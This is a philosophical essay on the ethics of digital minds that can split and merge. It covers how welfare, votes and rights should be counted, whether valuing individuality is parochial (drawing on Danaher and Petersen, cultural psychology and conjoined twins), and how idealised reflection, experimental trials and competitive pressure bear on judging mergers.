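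Sharing equally has problems too. Before the merger, Carol and the hundred others divided 1,010 units into 101 shares of 10. Afterwards there are only two minds, so equal shares would give Carol 505. Equal welfare would give her more, about 758, because the vast mind needs only a third as much to be as well off as she is. Either rule would leave people who merge with so much less that few would do it.

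If the vast mind got one share for each person who joined it, Carol would again get 10. This rule seems the fairest of the three at first, since nobody gains or loses a share because other people merged. But it would be harder to defend after a thousand years, when the vast mind would still get a hundred shares for people it might barely remember being.

The number of subjects could also matter apart from the total. A hundred minds that each suffer 10 units of pain suffer the same total as one vast mind that suffers 1,000, but in the second case a single subject bears all of it. Many people would think this worse, which suggests that a vast mind has an especially strong claim to relief from pain, even if it has no special claim to luxuries.

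Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about the welfare of conscious digital minds. For these questions, they told the experts to assume that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. Most doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind. But their median estimates suggested that digital minds together could match the capacity of a billion humans within five years, so they seem to have expected this capacity to come mainly from a great many minds rather than a few vast ones. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds especially important.

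### Votes and rights for minds that split

Giving each person one vote works partly because nobody can become a thousand people overnight. Suppose Albob lives in a town with 1,000 other voters, and the night before an election he copies himself until there are 1,001 of him. Each of them can think and has a stake in the result, so each seems to deserve a vote. Together they outvote the rest of the town by one, then merge again the next day.

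The town could prevent this by fixing the number of votes. Albob would have two votes, one from Albert and one from Bob, and if he split into ten minds, each would have a fifth of a vote. Nobody could then gain votes by splitting or lose them by merging. But each of the ten would still have only a fifth of a vote after living a separate life for fifty years, while Carol had a whole one. And a mind made from a million people could outvote 999,999 separate people, although it had considered the question only once.

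A waiting period would solve part of this problem. A copy might get a full vote after living separately for eighteen years, much as a child gets one at eighteen. A patient mind could still create voters in advance, but it would have to pay to run them until they could vote, and by then they might disagree with it. The town would also have to decide how many votes a merged mind should keep, and for how long.

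Rights against harm are simpler, because one person's protection doesn't use up anyone else's. If Albob splits into ten minds that can suffer, each needs the full right not to be tortured, since a tenth of that right would be useless. A right to keep running is harder, because every copy needs hardware, and Albob could claim more of it each time he split. The law could require him to set aside enough to support each copy before making it.

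Merging could also become a way to escape punishment. If Albert robs a bank and then merges with Bob, imprisoning Albob would also mean imprisoning someone who remembers being Bob, who was innocent. Parfit thought people might be less responsible for what they did long ago if little now connects them to it. This suggests a shorter sentence for Albob, but even a short sentence would punish what remains of Bob. It might be better to make Albob repay the money out of Albert's share of their property.

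The law might not need to count minds to handle property and contracts. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of corporation that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, so the AIs inside could copy themselves or merge without changing who owed what. But a corporation can't feel pain, so someone would still have to count the minds inside it to know how many needed protection.

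The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm might emerge within a decade of the first such mind, but they expected support for full civil rights to remain limited. For minds that can split and merge, there is a good case for granting protection from harm before full civil rights. If a mind turns out to be only part of another, protecting it does fairly little harm, but giving it a vote could decide an election.

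## Is valuing individuality parochial?

A rule such as one vote per person appeals most to people who already think that each separate person has their own claims. Danaher and Petersen point out that this conviction is fairly recent and somewhat local, so it may be parochial.

### The argument from moral change

Danaher and Petersen ask the reader to imagine being a white man in Europe in the late 1700s. He would probably have accepted slavery, colonialism and legal torture, and thought that women should not have the same legal rights as men. Very few people openly defend these views now. The argument moves from examples like this to individualism:

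1. If moral norms vary dramatically over time and between cultures, we should be open to the possibility that our own norms are wrong.
2. Moral norms do vary dramatically over time and between cultures.
3. So we should be open to the possibility that our own norms are wrong.
4. The Western liberal commitment to individualism is one of our current norms.
5. So we should be open to alternatives to individualism.

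Danaher and Petersen treat the argument as preliminary. It gives us a reason to consider whether individualism is mistaken, but no reason yet to believe that it is. People disagree about nearly everything in morality, so we would expect them to disagree about individualism whether or not it was right. Suppose Albert is 80 per cent confident in individualism, and thinks there was a 95 per cent chance of this much disagreement if it is right and a 99 per cent chance if it is wrong. Learning about the disagreement should then lower his confidence only to about 79 per cent.

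A value's recent and local origin doesn't prove much about whether it is right. The germ theory of disease is also recent, and it is true. We can't test moral claims by observation, as we can germ theory, so perhaps we should be less confident about morality in general, but that applies just as much to the values of older and more communal societies.

The historical examples may even support individualism. Campaigners against slavery and for women's rights mostly wanted the law to stop treating people as part of somebody else's household and recognise that they had claims of their own. If those changes were improvements, some of the best-known moral progress of the last 250 years was progress towards individualism. Someone could reply that the progress was in people caring about others more widely, and that this concern should extend to hiveminds next. But caring about an existing merged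 mind is very different from wanting to become part of one.

Danaher and Petersen also conclude that we should be willing to experiment. This takes an extra step, because we can be open to the possibility that something is good without being willing to try it. Whether we should try it also depends on what happens if it goes wrong.

They accept that an open mind still needs some standards, and choose ones with a long cultural history, such as intimacy, impartiality and meaning. But views about impartiality have also varied widely, and many societies have held that people owe far more to relatives than to strangers. If such variation is a reason to doubt individualism, it is also a reason to doubt impartiality.

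Danaher and Petersen add that people could move towards a hivemind gradually. Many already share photographs and passing thoughts publicly. An implant that let someone silently tell a husband it was time to leave a party would probably sell well, and later versions could carry sights and feelings. Danaher and Petersen think people could justify each step by the values they held at the time. That doesn't guarantee that the last step is a good one, because each step may change the values people use to judge the next.

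### How local is the individual?

Danaher and Petersen rely on two books about European thought for their history of individualism. Larry Siedentop's *Inventing the Individual* describes early Greek societies whose morality centred on the family and the state. J. B. Schneewind's *The Invention of Autonomy* (1998) traces how the Western commitment to the moral importance of the individual developed over several centuries. These histories make it hard to believe that individualism is simply how human beings think. But even a Greek son who owed everything to his father's household knew that he and his father were separate people.

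Buddhist philosophers make a more radical claim, that there is no person beyond a series of thoughts and feelings. Danaher and Petersen cite Monima Chadha, who holds that the Abhidharma tradition rejects both a self that lasts through a whole life story and a self that acts and owns its actions.

However, the doctrine that nobody has a lasting self does not imply that everyone shares one. Bob's thoughts and feelings still form a different series from Albert's. A merged mind would not have a lasting self either, so somebody who merged to join a larger self would still be mistakenly believing in one. The doctrine weakens one reason to fear merging, that it would destroy a self, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to merge.

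In *Culture and the Self*, the psychologists Markus and Kitayama (1991) distinguish two ways people understand themselves. People with an independent view explain their behavior mainly by their own thoughts, feelings and abilities. People with an interdependent view understand themselves through their relationships, and think maturity is largely a matter of controlling their own opinions and wishes to fit in. Markus and Kitayama associate the independent view with much of American and Western European culture, and the interdependent view with Japanese and other Asian cultures, as well as African, Latin American and many southern European ones.

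An American parent whose child won't eat supper might tell the child to think of the starving children in Ethiopia and be glad to be different from them. A Japanese parent might say that the farmer who worked hard to grow the rice will feel bad if the child doesn't eat it. Markus and Kitayama suspect that the independent view best fits white, middle-class American men and may be mainly a product of late industrial capitalism. If so, the view is local even within the United States.

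Later research has supported this contrast only in part. Most studies compared North Americans with East Asians, and their questionnaire results repeatedly did not show the expected differences. The questionnaires were flawed because people in some countries are more likely than others to agree with any statement, and someone who agrees with every statement scores as both highly independent and highly interdependent.

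*Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy* (Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, 2016) reports surveys of 2,924 students in 16 nations and then of 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. The results fitted some of Markus and Kitayama's predictions, but it took seven dimensions to describe how people differed, and each cultural group had its own ways of being both independent and interdependent. A society could, for instance, encourage people to express themselves and still expect them to put their relatives' goals first. Individualism is therefore not a single thing that the West has and everyone else lacks, which makes it harder to dismiss as a Western peculiarity or to defend as a package that people must accept or reject whole.

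A culture can also put the group first without denying that its members are distinct, and most collectivist cultures seem to do this. The Japanese parent's remark makes sense only if the farmer has feelings of his own, which the child doesn't share and might overlook. Duty and sacrifice likewise need at least two parties. Markus and Kitayama suggest that in some cultures a sense of belonging may occasionally become so strong that the relationship, rather than the individual, is the unit of conscious reflection. But this seems to describe what people are thinking about, in the way that a mother can be absorbed in her baby's hunger without feeling it herself.

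History and psychology provide many examples of people who ranked the individual lower than Western liberals do, but few, if any, of people who lived as though there were no distinct individuals. These examples are good evidence against the claim that the individual must always come first, but much weaker evidence that people could happily stop being individuals, as a complete merger would require.

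Markus and Kitayama think that people everywhere probably see themselves as physically distinct, and that they have some sense of a private inner self because nobody else can directly know their thoughts. But merging minds could give others that direct knowledge. A belief could be universal among humans and still be limited to creatures with separate minds. We can't yet ask anyone whose mind has merged with another, but we can ask conjoined twins, who have never had a body to themselves.

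### Two people who share a body

The historian Alice Dreger examined what conjoined twins say about their lives in her book *One of Us* (2004). According to MEL Magazine, she concluded that their desire to remain together is so widespread "as to be practically universal". Most didn't feel trapped or wish they had been born with separate bodies. Surgeons had separated hundreds of pairs without either twin's consent, largely because most were too young to give it. The first adults to consent were Laleh and Ladan Bijani, in 2003, when they were 29. They died within 90 minutes of each other after heavy blood loss. The New Atlantis' review of the book, also titled *One of Us*, notes that the Bijanis were unusual in wanting the operation.

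Lori and George Schappell, who were joined at the skull, lived to 62. They pursued separate careers, interests and relationships, according to WHYY's *Oldest living conjoined twins Lori and George Schappell* (2024). George ruled out separation in a 1997 documentary, asking, "Why fix what is not broken?" The twins also said they did not wish they had been born apart, The Irish Times (2024) reported.

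*One or two* (2003), a philosophical article about conjoined twins from Malta, questions whether such twins must be two people and whether each naturally wants to be separate. What adult conjoined twins say and do supports the second doubt, but gives much less support to the first.

Chang and Eng Bunker married two sisters and kept two houses. They spent a set number of days at Eng's house, where Chang did whatever Eng wished, and then moved to Chang's house and swapped roles. Daisy and Violet Hilton, famous in the 1920s, had a phone booth at home where one could talk to a lover without the other hearing. Carmen Andrade, who shares several organs with her sister Lupita, married in 2024. NDTV's *Conjoined Twins Open Up About Love, Life And Intimacy* describes sisters with distinct personalities who respect each other's boundaries.

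Dreger thinks singletons tie individuality too rigidly to anatomy. In a review of her book *One of Us*, Etter (2005) quotes her observation that conjoined twins develop "distinct but co-operative personalities". Dreger says conjoined Americans don't think they need a separate body to be independent, any more than other people need to grow their own food.

This evidence calls for caution, partly because some twins stay joined to avoid dangerous surgery. The Andrades declined surgery because it could have caused neurological damage or killed them, according to Hello!'s *Conjoined twins Carmen and Lupita Andrade clear up misconceptions about them*. The Schappells' remark about not wishing they had been born apart is more informative, because being born apart would have involved no surgery. Dreger also observes that most people readily accept the bodies they were born with, so conjoined twins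 might have been just as content had they been born separate. But singletons who are horrified by the thought of being joined to somebody may likewise just be accepting what they are used to.

The twins' accounts undermine the belief that people need their own bodies to live good lives as individuals, but support the belief that people care about having their own personality, plans and relationships. If people cared about these things only because they had their own bodies, the twins should care little about them. Yet they went to considerable trouble to live as two people.

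Most of these twins share no brain tissue, though, so their accounts reveal little about sharing thoughts. The Hogan twins, whose brains are connected, would be better witnesses, but they were still small girls when the journalist Susan Dominus described them in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*.

### Debunking both sides

A sceptic could say that the local circumstance behind our valuing individuality is having one mind in each skull, rather than having a separate body. Our ancestors each had one body and one brain, and they left descendants only if that body survived long enough. People who guarded their bodies and resisted others' control probably left more descendants. Natural selection would then have made us prize our separateness whether or not it was valuable, so our prizing it is no evidence of its value. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it explains why people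 hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true.

Korsgaard and Christie also trace individualism to how human bodies work, but they think this helps to justify it. They could say that our ancestors' attitude fitted the facts. If a stranger broke his leg, he was the one who couldn't walk, however much anybody sympathised. A feeling that arose because people really were separate isn't an illusion just because it was also useful.

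The debunking argument also can't show that separateness has no value. Natural selection explains why we hate pain, but hardly anyone concludes from this that pain isn't bad. At most, the argument means we need some reason for valuing separateness other than our strong feelings about it.

The evolutionary argument is more persuasive against our revulsion at merging. Our ancestors never met a merged mind, so natural selection could not adjust the feeling to whether merging was good or bad for people. Someone standing on a glass floor above a canyon may be terrified for a similar reason. The fear evolved in a world with cliffs but no glass floors, so it is a poor guide to whether the glass will hold.

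Natural selection probably also shaped the feelings that make merging attractive. People who stuck together survived dangers that killed loners, which may be why many of us enjoy being part of a crowd or a cause. Danaher and Petersen appeal to the wish to belong to something larger, but that wish is just as easy to explain away.

Suppose merged minds become common and almost all of them are glad to be merged. They might look back on us as we look back on the slaveholders of the 1700s. Their opinion would be persuasive if they had tried both ways of living and compared them. But if competition favours minds that never cared much about staying separate, as Sotala and Valpola expect, approval of merging could become almost universal without any mind changing its opinion.

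Merged minds' approval of merging would be at least as suspect as our revulsion at it. Natural selection never acted on our ancestors' attitudes to merging, because nobody could merge. Among digital minds, selection would act directly on those attitudes, and an engineer who wanted contented workers could program them to approve of merging.

We would learn more from minds that had not been selected for liking merger. Researchers could draw emulations by lot from a group of volunteers, merge some of them in pairs for a year, then separate them and ask whether they wanted to merge again. Nobody would be allowed to make extra copies in the meantime. The volunteers would still be more adventurous than most people, and the merger might have changed what they valued, but competition would not have removed everyone who disliked being merged.

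None of this makes the merged minds' happiness less real. If they enjoy their lives, that enjoyment counts towards their lives going well, whatever caused it. The same applies to the pleasure separate people take in being themselves. But neither group's satisfaction settles which way of living is better.

If we discount both groups' attitudes, we can still compare what the two ways of life contain. Albob can understand things that neither Albert nor Bob could understand alone, but he can't give Bob a present. In a world with only one mind, nobody else can notice its errors. A separate person and a merged mind could agree on all of this and still disagree about how much each point matters.

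Deciding whether it is parochial to value individuality requires values, and every value has some history in evolution or culture. If we rejected every value with such a history, we would have none left to judge anything by. It makes more sense to look for the particular values that depend on something merging would change.

### A test for parochial values

Suppose people in a fishing town think it shameful to let the lamp in a seaward window go out at night. They have a good reason, because boats steer by the lamps. Once the town builds a lighthouse, the boats no longer need the lamps, so that reason is gone, and anyone who still feels ashamed of a dark window is holding on to a parochial value. The townspeople also think it shameful to ignore someone who is drowning, and the lighthouse doesn't remove their reason for that.

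This suggests that we can test a value by imagining that the local circumstance has changed and seeing whether the reason for the value disappears. If a value has several reasons, each needs its own test. A value that fails may still be right where the old circumstance holds, just as the townspeople were right to keep their lamps lit before they had a lighthouse.

The test also applies to reasons for merging. Suppose two powerful minds want to merge only because no court could enforce an agreement between them. If such a court were created, they would no longer have a reason to merge.

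The local circumstance behind valuing individuality is that each human being has one body, one brain and one mind. People mostly want a body to themselves so that they can carry out their own plans without someone else controlling them. The conjoined Bunker twins managed this without separate bodies, although each had to give up control about half the time. Two emulations on one computer might not have to take turns. Separate bodies therefore seem to be one way of getting control over one's life, and valuing them as anything more than that looks parochial.

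There would still be reasons to value independent judgement even if there were no longer one mind per brain. One is that separate minds make different mistakes and can correct one another. This would still matter because merged minds would also make mistakes, and each mistake by a larger mind could do more damage. Mill's other reason, that using one's own judgement is part of living well, would also apply to a merged mind, since it could use its own.

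But these reasons don't require minds to be the size of a human being. If 21 judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 1.4 times in a million. Real judges share many errors and assumptions, so a society would need far more than 21 to get the same protection. Even so, correcting mistakes is a strong reason to have many independent minds instead of one, but only a weak reason to prefer eight billion separate people to a million merged minds.

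People also think that if someone is made worse off to benefit others, the others owe that person a justification. This obligation clearly doesn't depend on having separate bodies. In 2000, doctors wanted to separate the conjoined infant twins Gracie and Rosie Attard. The operation would kill Rosie, but the doctors expected both twins to die without it. The parents refused, and the doctors went to court and won.

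*Evaluation of the Ethical Controversies in Separation Surgery of Conjoined Twins* reviews arguments about operations in which the weaker twin dies. Some people defend them as protecting the stronger twin, whose body the weaker one depends on to survive. Others argue that the operation may be permissible if the harm it causes is a foreseen side effect and not the aim. People who make either argument assume that the weaker twin's death needs a justification, which it would not if sharing a body made her merely a part of the stronger twin.

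The demand for justification passes the test even if we imagine that the separate minds have gone as well, because the reason for it remains. When Albob gives up one pleasure for a greater one, he owes no explanation only because there is no second person to owe it to. He would owe Carol a justification as soon as his choices made her worse off. Anyone who wants to merge Albert and Bob also owes each of them a justification, and has to give it while they are still two people.

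## What would idealised reflection conclude about merging?

Two people could know exactly what Albert and Bob would gain and lose by merging and still disagree about whether they should. Philosophers often try to settle such disagreements by asking what people would value after idealised reflection, rather than what they value now.

An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams shows why this seems sensible. A man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He would stop wanting it if he knew, so he doesn't really have a reason to drink it. Albert might similarly want to merge with Bob because he thinks Bob is honest, when Bob has spent years defrauding his friends. If Albert found out, he would probably change his mind, and his new opinion would be the better guide.

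Most disagreement about merging isn't like this. Albert may want both to be closer to Bob and to stay a separate person, and he can't learn which matters more from any fact about Bob. Idealisation is much harder here because, on many of these theories, what Albert would want after reflecting is what makes something good for him, so there is no independent answer for him to discover.

### Three ways to idealise

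Some theories define what is good for a person by what an ideal adviser would want for them. In the version Peter Railton developed in the 1980s, Albert's adviser is Albert himself, but with full and vivid knowledge of his situation and no errors of reasoning. What is good for Albert is whatever this adviser would want the real Albert to want, which may differ from what the adviser would want for himself. The adviser already understands physics and has no use for a physicist's memories, but he might still advise Albert to merge with a physicist because Albert doesn't understand physics.

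The theory doesn't settle whether the adviser learns about merged life by reading every true description of it or by living it. He also has to stay enough like Albert for his advice to be about Albert's good, but it is unclear how similar he must be. If several equally well-informed versions of Albert are possible, they might give different advice, and the theory would then need a way to choose between them.

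A second method is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made popular. People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever they are less sure of until they are all consistent. Suppose Albert believes that people's lives are better the more they understand. He also believes that two close friends would make a terrible mistake by merging only to understand more. He could give up the principle, give up the judgement, or make an exception for friendship. The method requires him to remove the conflict, but he has to decide which belief to change.

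Danaher and Petersen appeal to this method when they judge individualism by older standards such as intimacy and impartiality. Someone surer of individualism than of impartiality could use the same method to reject the hivemind. Both sides would then have consistent beliefs, and a society that had to act would still need a way to combine them.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a method of idealised reflection for all of humanity, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes they came to share. Yudkowsky thought that steering the world into a narrow range of futures should take more agreement than ruling something out. A plan to merge all of humanity would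 therefore need very wide support, and strong objections from a minority might block it.

Growing up together could lead people to merge by accident. Suppose the AI simulates people discussing mergers for ten thousand years, and they learn to share memories to save time. They might merge before deciding whether merging was a good idea, and the AI would then get its answer from merged minds. Yudkowsky's AI could forbid its simulated people to share memories, but whoever made that rule would already have decided that separate people are the best judges of merging.

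It is also hard to know when reflection should stop. If a year of thought can correct Albert's mistakes, a thousand years could correct the mistakes he made in the first year. Albert could choose a stopping point himself, but he may be as undecided about how to reflect as he is about merging. Letting his idealised self choose is circular, because many bad procedures would produce someone who approves of them, as a cult's training often does.

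### Four judges of the same merger

Suppose Albert spends a year alone considering whether to merge with Bob, his closest friend, and has access to every fact that can be put into words. He would gain Bob's knowledge and never be lonely in the same way again, but he would lose Bob as a friend. His verdict may depend on what he reads first. If he spends January reading the letters of lonely people, he might rate the gain at 60 and the loss at 45. If he starts with memoirs by people who lost themselves in a marriage, he might rate the gain at 30 and the loss at 70. In either case, he has read everything by December. But if his early reading affected how he understood the rest, he could reach either verdict from the same information without making an obvious mistake.

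Thinking with other people would correct some of Albert's errors, since they would have started with different books. But they would still need a way to decide. Suppose a town of 900 people discusses merging until nobody has any false beliefs about it. The town has three options, and its people form three groups of 300.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | everyone merges | volunteers merge | nobody merges |
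| Liberals | volunteers merge | nobody merges | everyone merges |
| Cautious people | nobody merges | everyone merges | volunteers merge |

The cautious people want no mergers, but if some are going to happen, they would rather join than be the weak neighbours of a vast mind. In this town, 600 people prefer merging everyone to merging only volunteers, 600 prefer merging only volunteers to merging nobody, and 600 prefer merging nobody to merging everyone. Whatever the town chooses, two-thirds of its people would prefer another option.

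The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. More information wouldn't help the town, because nobody is mistaken about the facts. A rule that let each person decide for themselves would break the cycle and give the liberals their first choice. But that rule puts individual consent above the wishes of the majority, so the town would first have to agree on the importance of individuals.

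Albob remembers both Albert's life and Bob's, so he seems to know more about merging than Albert or anyone in the town. He is probably glad to exist. That doesn't mean Albert and Bob made a good choice, since a woman whose parents met because of a war can be glad to be alive without thinking the war was good.

Albob's values also come partly from the merger. Sotala and Valpola warn that combining two minds could produce new preferences that nobody could have anticipated. Suppose Albob cares mostly about elaborate patterns in mathematics. He might truthfully report that he has far more of what he cares about than Albert or Bob ever had. Albert could believe this in advance and still not want to merge. To defer to Albob, he would have to accept that the values a choice produces matter more than the values he has when he makes it. By that standard, he should also take a pill whose only effect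 was to make people glad they had taken it.

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed that an impartial observer should judge a society by imagining that she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Suppose a hundred small minds, each with a welfare of 10, could merge into one mind with a welfare of 300. If they stay separate, the observer can expect a welfare of 10. If all hundred would survive as the merged mind, she can expect 300, so she should favour the merger. But if the merger would replace a hundred lives with one, she has only a one in a hundred chance of having that life, which gives her an expected welfare of 3, so she should oppose it. She therefore has to decide whether the original minds would survive before she can judge the merger, and being impartial doesn't help her decide that.

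Another kind of impartial observer sympathises with everyone so completely that she feels all their gains and losses as her own. If Rawls was right that this treats many people as one, she is a poor judge of merging, because she already ignores the boundaries between people. She can treat Albert and Bob perfectly fairly and still miss whatever is good about their being two people.

All four judges could still agree about some mergers. Suppose Albert and Bob are emulations with nearly the same aims and no families, their computer is failing, and the only spare machine has room for one mind. Merging would then probably look better than letting either man be deleted. All four would also reject a merger that produced a mind in constant agony. They are much more likely to disagree when Albert and Bob could both live well apart, and Albob would also live well but in ways that neither man now cares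 about.

### Lives that are hard to compare

Albert has never been merged, so he may be unable to imagine what he is choosing. L. A. Paul discussed choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way that they couldn't have learned otherwise, and some also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is becoming a vampire. Every vampire recommends it, but a human can't tell whether the vampires have discovered something wonderful or have just turned into creatures that like being vampires.

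Paul suggested that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like, including how it will change them. Some people would want to discover what merging is like. Sotala and Valpola expect that some would merge just for the experience, and they mention, as a very speculative possibility, partly merging with an octopus to experience an alien way of thinking. Curiosity is a better reason for a trial than for a permanent merger, since someone who merges completely may not be there afterwards to find out what it is like.

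If the morality of minds that shared everything is as hard to imagine as Christie thought, we may be unable to judge whether becoming such minds would be good. Danaher and Petersen reply that only nearly complete mergers are that unfamiliar, and that people could reach them by small steps. The reply works well for mild connections. A couple who have shared what they see can make a reasonable guess about sharing what they hear. But they couldn't learn from those steps what it is like for two points of view to become one, because they would have had two points of view throughout.

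An ideal adviser is supposed to avoid this difficulty by knowing each life from the inside. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel doubted that one adviser could do this, because what some lives are like depends on what the person living them doesn't know. Someone who grows up in a closed religious community and has never heard of any other way to live has experiences that an adviser who remembers a dozen other lives can't have. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end, but would still have to weigh them from a particular point of view. People who had lived only one of the lives might not recognise that point of view as their own. Connie Rosati raised related doubts in 1995 about whether one person could bring such different points of view together.

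Merging is an especially difficult case for idealised reflection. Albert can't read Bob's mind, so he has to trust him, and that trust is part of what their friendship is like. An adviser who has Bob's memories can't feel it in the same way. But to know Albob's life from the inside, the adviser needs both men's memories in a single stream of thought, and a mind like that is more or less Albob. So an adviser can't have the most important information about merging without having already merged.

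Some philosophers conclude that when a person's possible ideal selves disagree, the actual person may choose which to trust. Albert could trust the version of himself who still loves Bob as a friend, or the one who understands the most. This lets him make a decision, but he can't defend it by claiming that reflection left him no alternative.

### What people could report afterwards

People who had merged and then separated might be better witnesses than people who had stayed merged or never merged. The reversible trials that Danaher and Petersen, and also Parfit, suggested would produce such witnesses. But they might not remember enough, since each would lose access to the other's knowledge once they separated. Sotala and Valpola mention mammals that sleep with one half of the brain at a time. The half that slept doesn't remember what happened while it was asleep until both halves have been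 awake together.

Something similar could happen to an economist who had merged with a physicist. After they separate, he might remember being thrilled by a connection between their subjects but no longer understand the physics. Sotala and Valpola also leave open whether there is a stage after which minds can't split without serious damage. If there is, nobody could come back to describe the deepest mergers, which are the ones we know least about.

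Even if volunteers remembered merging perfectly, their judgments of it might be hard to interpret. Suppose a hundred people merge in pairs for a month and then separate, and 80 of them want to go back. They may have found something valuable, or the merger may have made them dependent on it. Danaher and Petersen don't discuss how to tell which, but researchers could borrow methods from medicine. They could connect another hundred people to a device that gives similar pleasure without joining any minds. If 75 of those people want to go back to it, the pleasure probably explains most of the first result. The researchers could also ask everyone again a year later. A craving would usually have faded by then, but a vivid memory of something good might have faded too.

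Varying the partners would also help. If people who merged with monks come back praising silence and people who merged with gamblers come back praising risk, merging mainly passes on opinions. The volunteers might have picked up their enthusiasm for merging in the same way, from partners who already had it. Researchers could test this by pairing some volunteers with people who reluctantly agreed to take part.

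Copying would allow a closer comparison. Sotala and Valpola suggest that people who want to preserve their identity might let a copy merge, as long as at least one copy of the original survived. Albert could stay as he is while his copy, if it also agreed, merged with Bob for a year. The two Alberts would have started with the same values, so any difference in their opinions would have to come from what happened to them during that year. If the copy could persuade Albert using reasons Albert already recognised, the copy's approval would be good evidence in favour of merging. If the copy could only say that Albert would have to merge to understand, Albert would learn that merging changes people, but not whether it changes them for the better.

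Researchers might also split a merged mind and ask the resulting minds to reconsider the merger. If they made two copies of Albob, both would have the values that the merger gave him, so the second copy's opinion would add almost nothing to the first's. If they instead restored something like Albert and Bob, the opinions would be more independent, but the two men might have lost the understanding that made Albob approve. Albob might also refuse to separate.

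No single answer from these trials should be decisive. Suppose Albert wants to merge, Albob is glad of it, and Albert still approves a year after they separate. Ignorance might explain Albert's first answer and the merger's influence might explain Albob's, but neither easily explains why all three answers agree. If only Albob approves, the merger's influence is the most likely explanation.

A fairer experiment would have some minds begin as two and merge, and others begin as one and divide, before letting them choose how to go on. If nearly all chose to return to how they started, they would probably just be attached to what they knew first. If most of both groups chose the same arrangement, that would be much stronger evidence than either group's testimony alone. This goes well beyond the gradual trials that Danaher and Petersen recommend, and anyone who tried it would need a good justification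 for creating minds in order to divide them.

### Winning without approval

Trials like these take years, and merged minds might spread before anyone had the results. If competition favours minds willing to merge, most minds might eventually be merged, and people might take this as evidence that merging is good. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a general reason to doubt such conclusions: power wins competitions, and it isn't the same as goodness.

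Carlsmith thinks intense competition could wear away, among other things, reflection about what is good. Suppose two groups have equal resources, which grow by 1 per cent a week. One group stops growing for seventy weeks to think about whether to merge, while the other merges without thinking and keeps growing. By the end, the second group has about twice as much as the first. It would have the same lead whatever the first group concluded about merging.

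Carlsmith separates two ways competition can go wrong. In the first, everyone ends up worse off, as in an arms race that both sides would prefer to avoid. Merging could be like this if every group would rather stay separate but merges for fear that its rivals will. These groups would all welcome an enforceable agreement to stop merging. The number of mergers would then depend on how afraid the groups were, and would be very little evidence that they approved of merging.

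In the second, some values give the minds that hold them an advantage. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which only want to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. Nobody can make a deal with them to slow down, because they want to race. In his less extreme examples, an agent that doesn't care whether its values change can save the effort of preventing this, and an agent that never stops to think may gain from doing things it would reject if it did. Both could merge faster than careful agents, because they would skip most of the checks. The winners might therefore include many minds that would be horrified by what they had done if they ever thought about it.

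Who wins also depends on the conditions. Carlsmith remarks that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Similarly, merged minds might beat separate ones where courts are too weak to enforce contracts, and lose to them where courts are strong. It would be strange if being merged therefore felt better where courts are weak.

Minds may do work that serves someone else's values. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work because of what the parents care about. Similarly, separate people might own companies in which merged minds did nearly everything. Merged minds would then dominate the economy, even though its owners had never wanted to merge.

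Popularity is sometimes evidence of approval. Suppose a thousand people merge, each can leave at any time without losing income or friends, and 900 are still merged ten years later. This would be some reason to think merging suits them, though the merger might have changed what they wanted. If leaving meant they could no longer afford the hardware they run on, the fact that 900 stayed would be almost no evidence that merging suits them.

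Losing approval doesn't make a way of life worthless either. Carlsmith thinks a world of extremely competitive minds might still contain a good deal of consciousness, if consciousness comes with any intelligence that can model itself. But he also finds it plausible that such a world would be very bad, and so thinks we shouldn't simply let it happen. He favours limiting some kinds of competition, but worries that anyone with the power to do this might also end experiment and learning. Reflection about merging needs protection from both dangers, since people have no time to think when they are racing each other and may not be free to try anything new under tight control.

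### Would reflective people agree?

If people did have enough time, they might come to agree. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) considers whether society would reach a nearly ideal future if only a narrow range of futures came close. It points out that a rare outcome is much more likely when people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, even if only a few kinds of merging are good, people might find them by looking. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that people would have to try hard to work out what is morally best and act on it, even if it seemed strange at first.

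Reflection would probably bring people closer to agreement on the facts. They could find out whether splitting damages minds, whether separated people want to go back, and whether merged minds make fewer mistakes. Anyone who opposed merging only because they expected it to cause brain damage would change their mind if they learned that it didn't. This might settle a large part of the disagreement, since hardly anyone knows much about merging yet.

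Values are less likely to converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there is no moral truth apart from what people care about, people who start with different values are unlikely to end up with the same very specific ones. If there is such a truth, it might be too alien to motivate anyone. Albert could find no flaw in an argument that separate persons don't matter and still not want to lose Bob.

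In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes two views that could easily survive reflection. On a "humanity forever" view, a great future has to be recognisably human in its values, and a future run by other kinds of minds might seem empty even if those minds had reflected carefully and done nothing offensive. On the opposite view, a great future has to be radically different from the present, perhaps in who lives there as well as what they value. People with the first view would probably refuse most complete mergers, while people with the second might think it a waste for minds to stay human-sized. Moorhouse thinks the two sides might be able to trade.

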